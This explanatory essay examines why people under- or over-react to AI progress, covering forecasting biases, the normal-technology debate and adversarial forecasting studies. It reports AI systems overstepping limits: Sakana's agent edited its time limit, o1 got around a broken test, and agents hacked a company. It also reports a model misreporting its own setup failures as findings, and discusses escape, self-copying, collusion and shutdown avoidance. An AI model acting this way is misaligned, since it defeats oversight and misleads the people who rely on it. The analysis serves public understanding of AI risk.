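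Someone who expects AI to be doing two-hour tasks in three years may be neglecting compound growth, or may think that progress is about to slow. The earlier errors were clearly mistakes, because the Swiss students were given a fixed growth rate and the Americans in the first Covid study were guessing numbers that already existed. An experiment could separate the two explanations for AI forecasts by asking people how often they expect the time horizon to double over the next three years, and then how long it will be at the end. Someone who answers "every seven months for three years" and "two hours" has misjudged the growth. If they instead expect the doublings to stop, they have a different view of AI, and teaching them about compound growth should not change it.

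People may also not know the growth rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks seven years later than the experts did. Respondents had to estimate the time until a threshold is reached, which Schonger and Sele found people do well. But their students had been told how fast the disease was spreading, while few members of the public could say how fast time horizons are growing. Missing information looks like a better explanation of the seven-year gap than a failure to compound.

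Correcting the bias should raise someone's estimate of what AI will be able to do, but it may not make them more alarmed. More infections are bad in themselves, and in March 2020 people knew of a measure that would slow them. More capable AI might cure diseases or cause a catastrophe, and people disagree about whether slowing it would work. A person who expects fast progress may be hopeful about it, as the institute's superforecasters were.

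The first Covid study does suggest a less obvious way people might underestimate AI's progress. Participants thought the early numbers had been higher than they were, which made the rise look gentler. Similarly, someone who remembers the chatbots of 2022 as better than they were would see little improvement since. People could make this mistake without forecasting anything, and it would be easy to test by showing them old and new answers without dates.

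A chart's scale could also affect how people judge AI progress. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports an experiment, conducted during the pandemic, in which 122 participants underestimated growth most when the chart had a linear scale and less when the scale was logarithmic. METR's fitted trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so someone can continue the exponential by extending the line with a ruler. On a linear chart, the same data look almost flat for years before rising sharply, and the viewer has to guess how steep the next part will be.

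### The opposite mistake

Teaching people to respect exponential growth can lead them to extend it too far. US infections reached about 200,000 by the end of March 2020. Had they kept doubling every three days, they would have passed the country's entire population in early May. Someone who had learned the lesson of the second Covid study perfectly, but applied it for five weeks instead of one, would have made an impossible forecast. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all processes people describe as exponential have some limit, so a curve that levels off may describe the long run better.

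O'Neill and colleagues warn against underestimating exponential growth, but their own forecast shows the risk of relying on an exponential trend. From a doubling time of about seven months in the length of tasks AI can complete, they calculate that AI will be more than 1,000 times as capable as today within six years. That requires ten more doublings in a row. It also equates completing tasks 1,000 times as long with being 1,000 times as capable, although nobody has a scale for measuring AI's capability in multiples. They do add that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks.

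So far, people who extended METR's seven-month doubling trend have forecast too little progress, because growth sped up. They compounded correctly, so exponential growth bias cannot explain their error. The accuracy of forecasts up to 2026 also doesn't show where growth will slow. An epidemic slows as the virus runs out of people to infect, and epidemiologists can count the population in advance. AI progress may slow for lack of chips, electricity or useful training problems, but it is much harder to say at what level of ability that would happen.

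### When machines stop being impressive

Even people who judge the growth correctly may stop reacting to it. The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the usual example, and people have since discounted conversation and essay writing too. If people keep raising the standard just beyond what machines can do, AI will seem to fall short no matter how much it improves.

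Moving the goalposts is sometimes justified, because some tests deserve to be dropped. Arithmetic is hard for people, and before calculators someone might have taken skill at it as proof of a mind. Calculators showed that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without being able to do anything else. Suppose a person gives a 10% chance that a certain program has general intelligence, and believes that a program with it would pass some test 90% of the time and one without it 10% of the time. If the program passes, the person should raise the estimate to 50%. If engineers then show that programs without general intelligence pass 80% of the time, the person should lower the estimate to 11%.

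Deciding that a test was poor after a machine passes it becomes suspect when it happens every time, because then no result could change the sceptic's view. Sceptics can guard against this by naming the next test in advance and saying what a pass would mean. The sceptical computer scientists Aaronson recalled had done so, and he changed his mind when the signs appeared. The reply that a test was poor also concerns only what the test reveals about general intelligence. An agent that can break into a company's network is dangerous to that company whether or not anyone regards hacking as a sign of intelligence.

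*Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a 2024 post by Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, applies a similar thought to danger. It discusses two incidents from that summer and autumn. A program from the company Sakana AI, built to do scientific research on its own, ran into a time limit and edited its code to extend it. OpenAI's model o1, which had been code-named Strawberry, was taking a hacking test when the computer it was meant to attack failed to start. It found a misconfigured part of the surrounding system and used that to get the answer. People had long imagined that everyone would take the danger seriously once an AI broke out of its confines, but when something like it happened, the explanation was mundane, since both programs were trying to complete the task they had been given.

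A mundane explanation can be a sound reason not to panic about a single incident, but people who judge each incident only against the one before can miss a large overall increase. If each incident is 50% worse than the last, someone who reacts only to an incident at least twice as serious as the one before will never react, even though after ten steps the incidents are about 58 times as serious as at the start. On this account, following AI closely can make people calmer without giving them any better reason to be calm. In 2024 o1 got around a broken test, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Someone who had followed every case in between might see the hack as one more step, while someone who had heard of none of them could find it shocking.

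Opinion polls fit this explanation only loosely. In Pew's surveys, Americans' concern about AI jumped just after ChatGPT appeared and has hardly changed since, even though AI has improved enormously. Habituation would produce that pattern, but the same pattern would appear if people in 2023 already expected roughly this much progress and worried about it then. Concern among young adults has risen sharply since 2024, so at least that group has not stopped reacting.

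### Waiting for an alarm that never rings

Yudkowsky offered a social explanation in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when seated with two actors who ignored it. People look to others to judge whether a situation is an emergency, and if everyone does this while trying to appear calm, they all conclude that nothing is wrong.

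Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. Most people know that an alarm is weak evidence of fire, since it is usually a drill, but nobody looks foolish for walking out once it rings. He thought AGI would have no equivalent. There would be signs, but experts would be able to explain each one away until very late. He added that even the people who build a technology can misjudge how near it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years off, and they flew two years later.

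Unlike growth bias, this explains how a whole profession could stay calm while many of its members felt uneasy. If it is correct, people would express more worry in private than in front of colleagues, and a respected person who spoke up would bring others along. Several statements by prominent researchers since 2023 have served as small alarms by making it easier to voice concern, but none has led to the general response that Yudkowsky wanted.

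The analogy with smoke works only if the people who stay seated are making a mistake. Latané and Darley's room was not on fire, so a student who guessed that the smoke was harmless would have been correct. A calm researcher may be looking to colleagues for reassurance, or may have examined the evidence and found it weak, and an outside observer can't tell which. The essay's argument is also hard to test if every failure to react counts as evidence for it. Its strongest point is that calm among experts is poor evidence of safety, because each expert may be relying on the others.

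### An hour of argument at Harvard

If people are calm largely because they haven't heard the case for alarm, hearing it should change their minds, and newcomers should change most. Kestin and Soares tested this at a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, followed by 13 minutes of audience questions.

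About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Describing this as a rise from 50% to 70% overstates the change, because the ranges are so wide. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

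| Had heard of the arguments before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One would expect this pattern if the arguments were new to some people but not to others. It also fits with Field's short reading passages, which had no detectable effect on machine learning researchers. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people out of ten, too few to show a trend. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have given more weight to one of Kestin's counterarguments, that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

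Before the event, though, people's familiarity with the arguments had no significant correlation with their estimates. The less familiar gave higher estimates only afterwards. Newcomers may have been no calmer than the experts at first because people who spend an evening at a talk about human extinction have probably started to worry already. This audience's initial median was 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

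No comparison group heard a different talk, so there is no way to tell how much of the rise came from the strength of Soares's case and how much from sitting in a sympathetic crowd. Attendees might also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though they answered anonymously. Soares co-wrote the study and has an interest in showing that his arguments persuade people, but the report does include the results among experts, which are unfavorable to him.

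The share of people who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority had little room to grow and rose from 93% to 96%, but the share who agreed *strongly* rose from 73% to 85%. People also became more confident in their estimates, with the largest increase, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, among those who had known only a little about the subject. An hour's discussion may have given them good reasons for that confidence, or they may not yet have heard the best counterarguments. The second survey took place straight after the event, so it did not measure whether their new estimates lasted.

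## Can fast AI progress be accepted without alarm?

A person who knows the case for alarm and expects AI to keep improving quickly can still be calm because they think society will take decades to absorb it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his collaborator Sayash Kapoor hold this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually. They argue that the pace of change depends mainly on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life after its invention.

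Narayanan and Kapoor do not use "normal" to mean weak or predictable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told readers who had warmed to the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it. They also note that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted had not materialised. Some readers accept most of the argument but not the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, agrees that diffusion is slow and that benchmarks can mislead, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

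### Methods, products and use

A new AI method affects society only after companies build products with it and people change how they work. In slides summarising the argument, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure and limits on speed.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
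| Products | AI code editors | Trials of people with and without the tool | Turning a capable system into a reliable one |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tool safely |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

The benefits of electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also required hiring and training workers differently.

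Counting users can overstate how far AI has spread. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that AI raises output by a quarter during the hours when people use it, so the uncertainty is about the number of hours. If AI helped equally well in 40% of work hours, productivity would be 10% higher.

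Someone who follows benchmarks and someone who follows productivity can both read their data correctly and still disagree about whether AI is moving fast. Narayanan and Kapoor think productivity is the measure that matters, because the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its use. They say their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

### Slow where mistakes are costly

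Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where errors do the most harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques.

One reason is that complex systems fail in ways that tests miss. The company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting the illness from its treatment. Such predictions don't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the illness.

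Learning from mistakes is also hard when each one has serious consequences. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game has no such consequences. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round safe. Narayanan and Kapoor see a milder version of this problem in agents that book travel or deal with customers, which can be capable without being reliable. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they have since helped write a paper that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy.

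Benchmarks can hide this gap. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mainly tests knowledge of the law, which suits a language model. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement, and good lawyers may disagree about the right strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it tends to resemble the work that defines a profession.

### Keeping people in charge

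Slow diffusion is reassuring only if people stay in control of the AI they eventually use. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. They think people can limit how much power they give even a very capable system. Many of the methods they propose for this come from ordinary engineering. These include auditing a system before use, giving it access only to what its task requires, and making its actions reversible. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of supervising AI.

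Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to help, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, became the leader in self-driving cars. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and prepared to shut down, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause these outcomes, though a handful of companies is weak evidence for a general rule. They offer social media as a counterexample, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product there and regulators have been slow to act.

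Control would be much harder if AI could outwit the people supervising it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will greatly surpass people who have AI tools of their own, except in fields such as chess where speed of calculation is decisive. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can do at such tasks, and that skilled people are already close to the limit.

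The argument affects both sides of the expected-loss rule that divided Anna and Ben. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against superintelligence would be harmful, because restricting who can have powerful models would concentrate the market and leave society less resilient. They also think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability the rule requires.

### The boldest users set the pace

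The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group argues that the two looked at the most cautious adopters, but that the most aggressive ones will determine the pace.

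A hospital may need months of meetings, a large contract and staff training to introduce a sepsis tool, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT can just ask for one. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

These figures weaken the idea that cautious institutions keep AI out of important work, because their employees can bring it in anyway. They are less persuasive evidence that AI is making the decisions. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check one treatment plan a month counts as a user but remains responsible for the plan. The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure of influence, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon despite the company's influence. By the same reasoning,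 a single conversation with a chatbot could shape a government policy.

The project also doubts that companies are as careful as the argument requires. An update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler". X briefly took it down, but millions of people kept asking it factual questions after it returned. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system lacking common sense would fail in minor roles long before anyone trusted it with major ones. Grok failed in a fairly minor role, as they would expect, but this did little to reduce people's trust in it.

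The project points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. It takes this as a sign that self-driving cars have taken two decades because of how much data current AI needs, which could change, and not because of a fixed limit on the pace of progress. A commenter who had taught adults to ride motorcycles questioned the comparison, because learners seem to rely mostly on bodily skills they already have. A machine without those skills might need far more practice even if it learned equally well from each example.

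The project also sees no reason why human ability should be the limit in forecasting or persuasion. An observer in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but superforecasters later beat them, and teams with better tools then beat individual superforecasters. The project concedes that forecasting is a favorable example and may have little room left for improvement.

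In the project's view, ordinary security will stop working if AI becomes far more capable than people. A good password protects someone from most criminals, but not from a determined national intelligence service. Spy agencies protect their computers but also worry about whether their staff are loyal, and alignment is roughly the AI equivalent of that loyalty. The project still supports control in the early stages because it allows time to find something better.

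The two sides also disagree about how to treat a risk that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative because research might show that the true risk is zero, just as further observations showed that the asteroid YR4 would not hit Earth in 2032. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more evidence is unlikely to settle the odds. The project objects that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On one forecasting site, the middle half of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranges from 16% to 40%. The project adds that being very unsure whether something is safe doesn't justify treating it as safe.

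### When the developer is also the user

The case for slow diffusion is weakest for AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they build it. Their staff are expert users, and the AI Futures Project notes that the companies face little regulation. If a model speeds up their research, they get the next model sooner.

The table illustrates the difference with invented figures. Both organisations wait two years for a new method, but the hospital then needs much longer to get a reliable product and reorganise around it.

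| | Hospital | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 2 years | 2 years |
| Reliable product | 5 years | 3 months |
| Reorganising work | 15 years | 3 months |
| **Total** | **22 years** | **2.5 years** |
| **Total if AI halves the first stage** | **21 years** | **1.5 years** |

Faster research cuts the hospital's wait by about 5% and the company's by 40%. The company can also use its gain to shorten the next round. Inside the company, greater use of AI leads to greater capability, so the two curves no longer move independently. Slow adoption in the wider economy would be poor evidence of how fast both were rising inside the company.

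Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, discussed this possibility with Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). She fears that companies will use AI mainly for research on AI and computer hardware, and put only enough effort into products to stay in business. Most of the effects on everyone else would then arrive late and close together, perhaps after only a few years, leaving governments too little time to respond.

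Narayanan called this a fair concern but thought it unlikely, because he believes AI must learn much of what it needs from real-world use. He also predicted that AI would affect the rest of the world gradually, whatever happened inside AI companies. He accepted that people might one day run companies in name only, deferring to AI on strategy because every competitor did the same. He expected this change to take decades and was not sure it was a safety risk.

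Cotra said she and Narayanan were asking almost opposite questions. He was asking when AI would have spread to every job, which depends on the most conservative adopters, while she was asking where its first explosive consequences would appear, which could be in a single place. She added that regulation and human preferences would not slow harmful uses the way they slow helpful ones.

This last point limits the comparison with electricity. A factory had to adopt electricity before electricity could change it, but an AI agent can hack a company that has not adopted AI. The agents at OpenAI that hacked another company in 2026 did not need the victim to introduce a new business model or training programme. Slow adoption can delay the harms that come from relying on AI, but it does not protect against attacks by AI that someone else is running.

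Narayanan had already told Cotra that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself, and should not let safety depend on preventing it. He hoped that encounters with weak models would help society build up defences, like an immune system, before strong ones arrived. On that view, an escape is unsurprising, and the important evidence is whether defences improve faster than attacks. Cotra doubted that people could rely on some AIs to restrain others, since misaligned systems might cooperate against human control.

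### What would change their minds

Cotra and Narayanan spent much of the conversation looking for evidence that would favor one of their views over the other. Narayanan said how he would interpret several possible findings.

| Possible finding | Narayanan's response |
|---|---|
| Skills learned in games carry over well to open-ended tasks | Strong evidence against his speed limit |
| A small team builds an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even if it is slow and expensive | "Super convincing" |
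| By 2026, a general assistant handles emails and flights well enough that he would want to use it | "A big shift" |
| As AI improves, cyberattackers gain more than defenders | There may be a level of capability at which to consider braking |
| AI companies let AI lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums | Would substantially change his views |
| A trial shows that AI can guide high school students through making smallpox | Some form of pause might be justified, if it would keep the models from attackers |

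He qualified the last answer. He would prefer to screen the materials needed for a biological weapon, and he thought a pause would achieve nothing if freely available models were just as capable.

Cotra was readier to name tests than to say which results would reassure her. She wanted to know how well training on games, simulations and work inside AI companies transfers to messy tasks elsewhere, including making money and avoiding shutdown. By her argument, poor transfer should make her calmer. If an AI system needed vast amounts of data from each job before it could do it, harms would tend to appear first in smaller forms, giving people many chances to correct them. She said she wanted the world to be like that but thought it could plausibly turn out otherwise.

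They also explained agents' unreliability differently. Narayanan saw several barriers, including cost, missing context and attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. Cotra suspected that agents mostly lacked one or two skills, such as noticing their own mistakes, and might become reliable quickly once they had them. Narayanan agreed this was possible but still expected slow progress.

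Cotra and Narayanan both supported making AI companies disclose more about how they use AI internally. METR's review of Anthropic in October 2026 provided a small part of that information. It found that AI was speeding up the company's own research, which supports Cotra's view because she had worried about this kind of feedback. But research speed does not show whether AI is leading teams or controlling money, so the finding alone does not meet the condition Narayanan had accepted.

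### Bottlenecks in late 2026

The slow-diffusion camp has become more interested in what happens inside AI companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. The first question on its agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed this possibility in 2025, but somewhat as an aside, because they considered the speed of progress in methods "not directly relevant" to AI's effects. They now want early warning of it, which concedes to Cotra that work inside AI companies should be monitored, but they have not adopted her expectations about what monitoring will find.

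Kapoor and colleagues chart views by how seriously people take AI's potential and the bottlenecks to its effects. They put many AI chief executives among those who take only the potential seriously, and say some of the industry's fiercest critics share that picture. Others take the bottlenecks seriously but treat existing institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, they want to ask how regulators could make trials faster. Successful reforms of that kind would also weaken one of the original reasons for expecting slow change.

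They base their doubts about self-improvement on a "growing chasm" between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

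The result was the same for newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that top Epoch's general capability index. The failure of the highest scorers supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that benchmark scores are a poor guide to practical value, and their account of why economic effects have lagged. It doesn't show how long the lag will last, because the study measures how well the models perform, not how fast they are improving.

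Epoch's experience with one task supports the other side. It dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Quality had been the main obstacle, and Epoch did not need decades to adapt once the model was good enough. A small group of AI researchers can adopt AI much more freely than a hospital can, but AI companies can adopt it even more freely than Epoch.

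Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen to more tasks as AI crosses the 100% mark, and their account suggests that the time savings could come suddenly. Suppose a job has 20 requirements and takes a person ten hours. Reviewing an AI's attempt takes three hours, and fixing each failed requirement takes half an hour. If the AI meets 65% of the requirements, seven fail and the person still spends 6.5 hours on the job. At 95%, they spend 3.5 hours. If the AI becomes so dependable that nobody needs to review its work, they spend none, so the last five percentage points save more time than the previous thirty. Across the economy, the change would still be gradual if different tasks reached that point years apart, but abrupt if many reached it together, which Cotra thinks could happen if companies succeed in building a truly general system.

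The same arithmetic applies to AI research, where people can remain a bottleneck while AI speeds up the rest of the work. If AI does 60% of the work ten times as fast and people do the other 40% at their old speed, research as a whole goes about 2.2 times as fast, close to the doubling that METR estimated for Anthropic. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise this above 2.5 while people kept their 40%. If AI did 90% of the work at the same tenfold speed, research would go more than five times as fast. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic from growing, but Kapoor and colleagues think open-ended research may be one.

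## What still divides the two sides after long argument?

In one conversation, Cotra and Narayanan named findings that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people eight weeks to do the same exercise and asked them to put numbers on their answers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. A journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

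The project followed a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some commentators, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case for alarm and needed more time to absorb it.

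For the new project, the institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them. In April and May 2023 the two groups argued on a private forum, and each person had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. The sceptics also did background reading and questioned outside experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

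Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

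After two months of debate, every sceptic was still less worried than every member of the concerned group. The two sides had moved slightly closer, but little of that came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

Part of the gap could have come from the strict definition, since a few survivors in a remote place might prevent extinction. But when the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

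### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: the groups misunderstood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they had deeper differences in worldview.

As a check for misunderstanding, all participants were asked at the end to name the three best arguments on each side, and their lists largely matched. Sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. Concerned participants gave the same arguments when summarising the sceptics' case. Both groups listed fast progress, the difficulty of alignment and commercial pressure to be careless among the best reasons for worry. Sceptics were more likely to add that a sufficiently terrible outcome calls for caution even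 if it is unlikely.

Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem. But someone can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The sceptics chosen had also already spent months in a tournament on the same subject and given estimates below 1%, so they were unlikely to include many people who were easily persuaded by the usual arguments. At the Harvard lecture, newcomers' estimates rose most. The project is therefore better evidence about committed opponents than about people hearing the arguments for the first time.

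### How to score a crux

If the groups disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years, events by 2030 should narrow their disagreement. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute turned 33 of them into questions that each person spent about ten minutes on. It also asked people to spend an hour forecasting each of four questions, some of which were versions of the ten-minute ones.

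Participants estimated the chance of each event and the chance of existential catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then worked out what each person must believe if it did not happen. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some event. The participant would lower the estimate to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. Weighted by their chances, these average to the original figure:

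0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

A consistent forecaster cannot expect new evidence to lower their estimate on average, because if they did, they should lower it now. They can still expect the estimate to move. Here it would fall by 18.8 points one time in five and rise by 4.7 points the other four times, so the average size of the change would be about 7.5 points.

The study scores a crux by how much uncertainty it would remove. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability p is

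H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, equals 1 when the probability of an AI catastrophe is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. At 25% it is 0.811. It would be 0.335 if the event happened and 0.878 if it did not, for a weighted average of 0.769. Learning whether the event happened would therefore remove 0.042 on average, or about 5% of the initial uncertainty. Knowing for certain whether AI would cause the catastrophe would remove all of it.

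A score of 5% was good for a crux in this project. When the researchers picked out each person's own best question, the median score was 5.3% among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics. The concerned group cared most about progress on alignment, war between major powers and tests for dangerous abilities. Sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everybody and whether an AI would swing an election on its own. Both groups would also learn a lot from whether the people they already trusted changed their minds.

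The outcomes of several widely discussed questions would hardly have changed the participants' estimates. In both groups, the median person would not have changed their estimate if US economic growth averaged 4% or more until 2030. Whether AI solved novel mathematical problems also made little difference. The concerned group's median estimate was 20% if it did and about 24% if it did not, and the sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. Mathematical results of that kind helped to alarm Aaronson in 2026, but these participants already expected very capable AI and disagreed about what it would do.

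### Why the best shared crux closes only 5% of the gap

The answer to a question can be very informative to one person without bringing two people closer to agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated how much each answer would be expected to narrow the gap between each sceptic and each concerned participant, across 121 pairs.

The best question was whether, by the end of 2030, tests would lead METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group to conclude that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. The table shows the forecasts of Blake and Yael, the report's names for the median pair on this question.

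| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If testers found the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael's estimate would rise by almost eight points and Blake's would hardly move. If testers did not find them, Yael's estimate would fall somewhat and the gap would shrink. The researchers combined the pair's estimates of how likely testers were to find the abilities into a single probability of about 22%. With that probability, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the researchers' own measure, which uses a logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%.

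Yael would expect less convergence than this. At Yael's own odds of 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because consistent forecasters cannot expect their own estimates to fall on average. The predicted convergence comes from giving weight to Blake's view that the abilities are less likely to appear. Two people can still converge a lot when an answer surprises one of them, though neither can expect to be the one surprised.

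Someone with a very low estimate of the risk must also think that estimate is unlikely to rise much. If they put the risk at 0.1%, they cannot consistently believe there is more than a one in ten chance that events by 2030 will raise their estimate to 1%, because that alone would put their present estimate above 0.1%. And much could happen in the seventy years between 2030 and 2100 that no early test would reveal.

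The 5% figure is for the median pair and a single question. For another pair, Flint and Riley, the same question was expected to remove 23% of the disagreement. Nobody estimated the combined effect of several surprises, and there may be better questions that the participants did not think of. These participants did not expect any one of the proposed events to settle much, but events could still narrow the gap between the two sides by 2030.

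Some evidence could drive people further apart. Ten of the 22 participants thought catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in any year before 2070, eight thought it would be less likely, and four saw no difference. Some reasoned that such a boom would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others that it would show AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

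### A thousand years instead of eighty

The gap shrank when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. These included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
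| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the periods do not add up exactly to the totals, but the pattern is clear. The concerned group expected the danger to arrive this century or probably not at all, while the sceptics spread it over many centuries. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the sceptics' long-run worry as one of the project's thought-provoking results.

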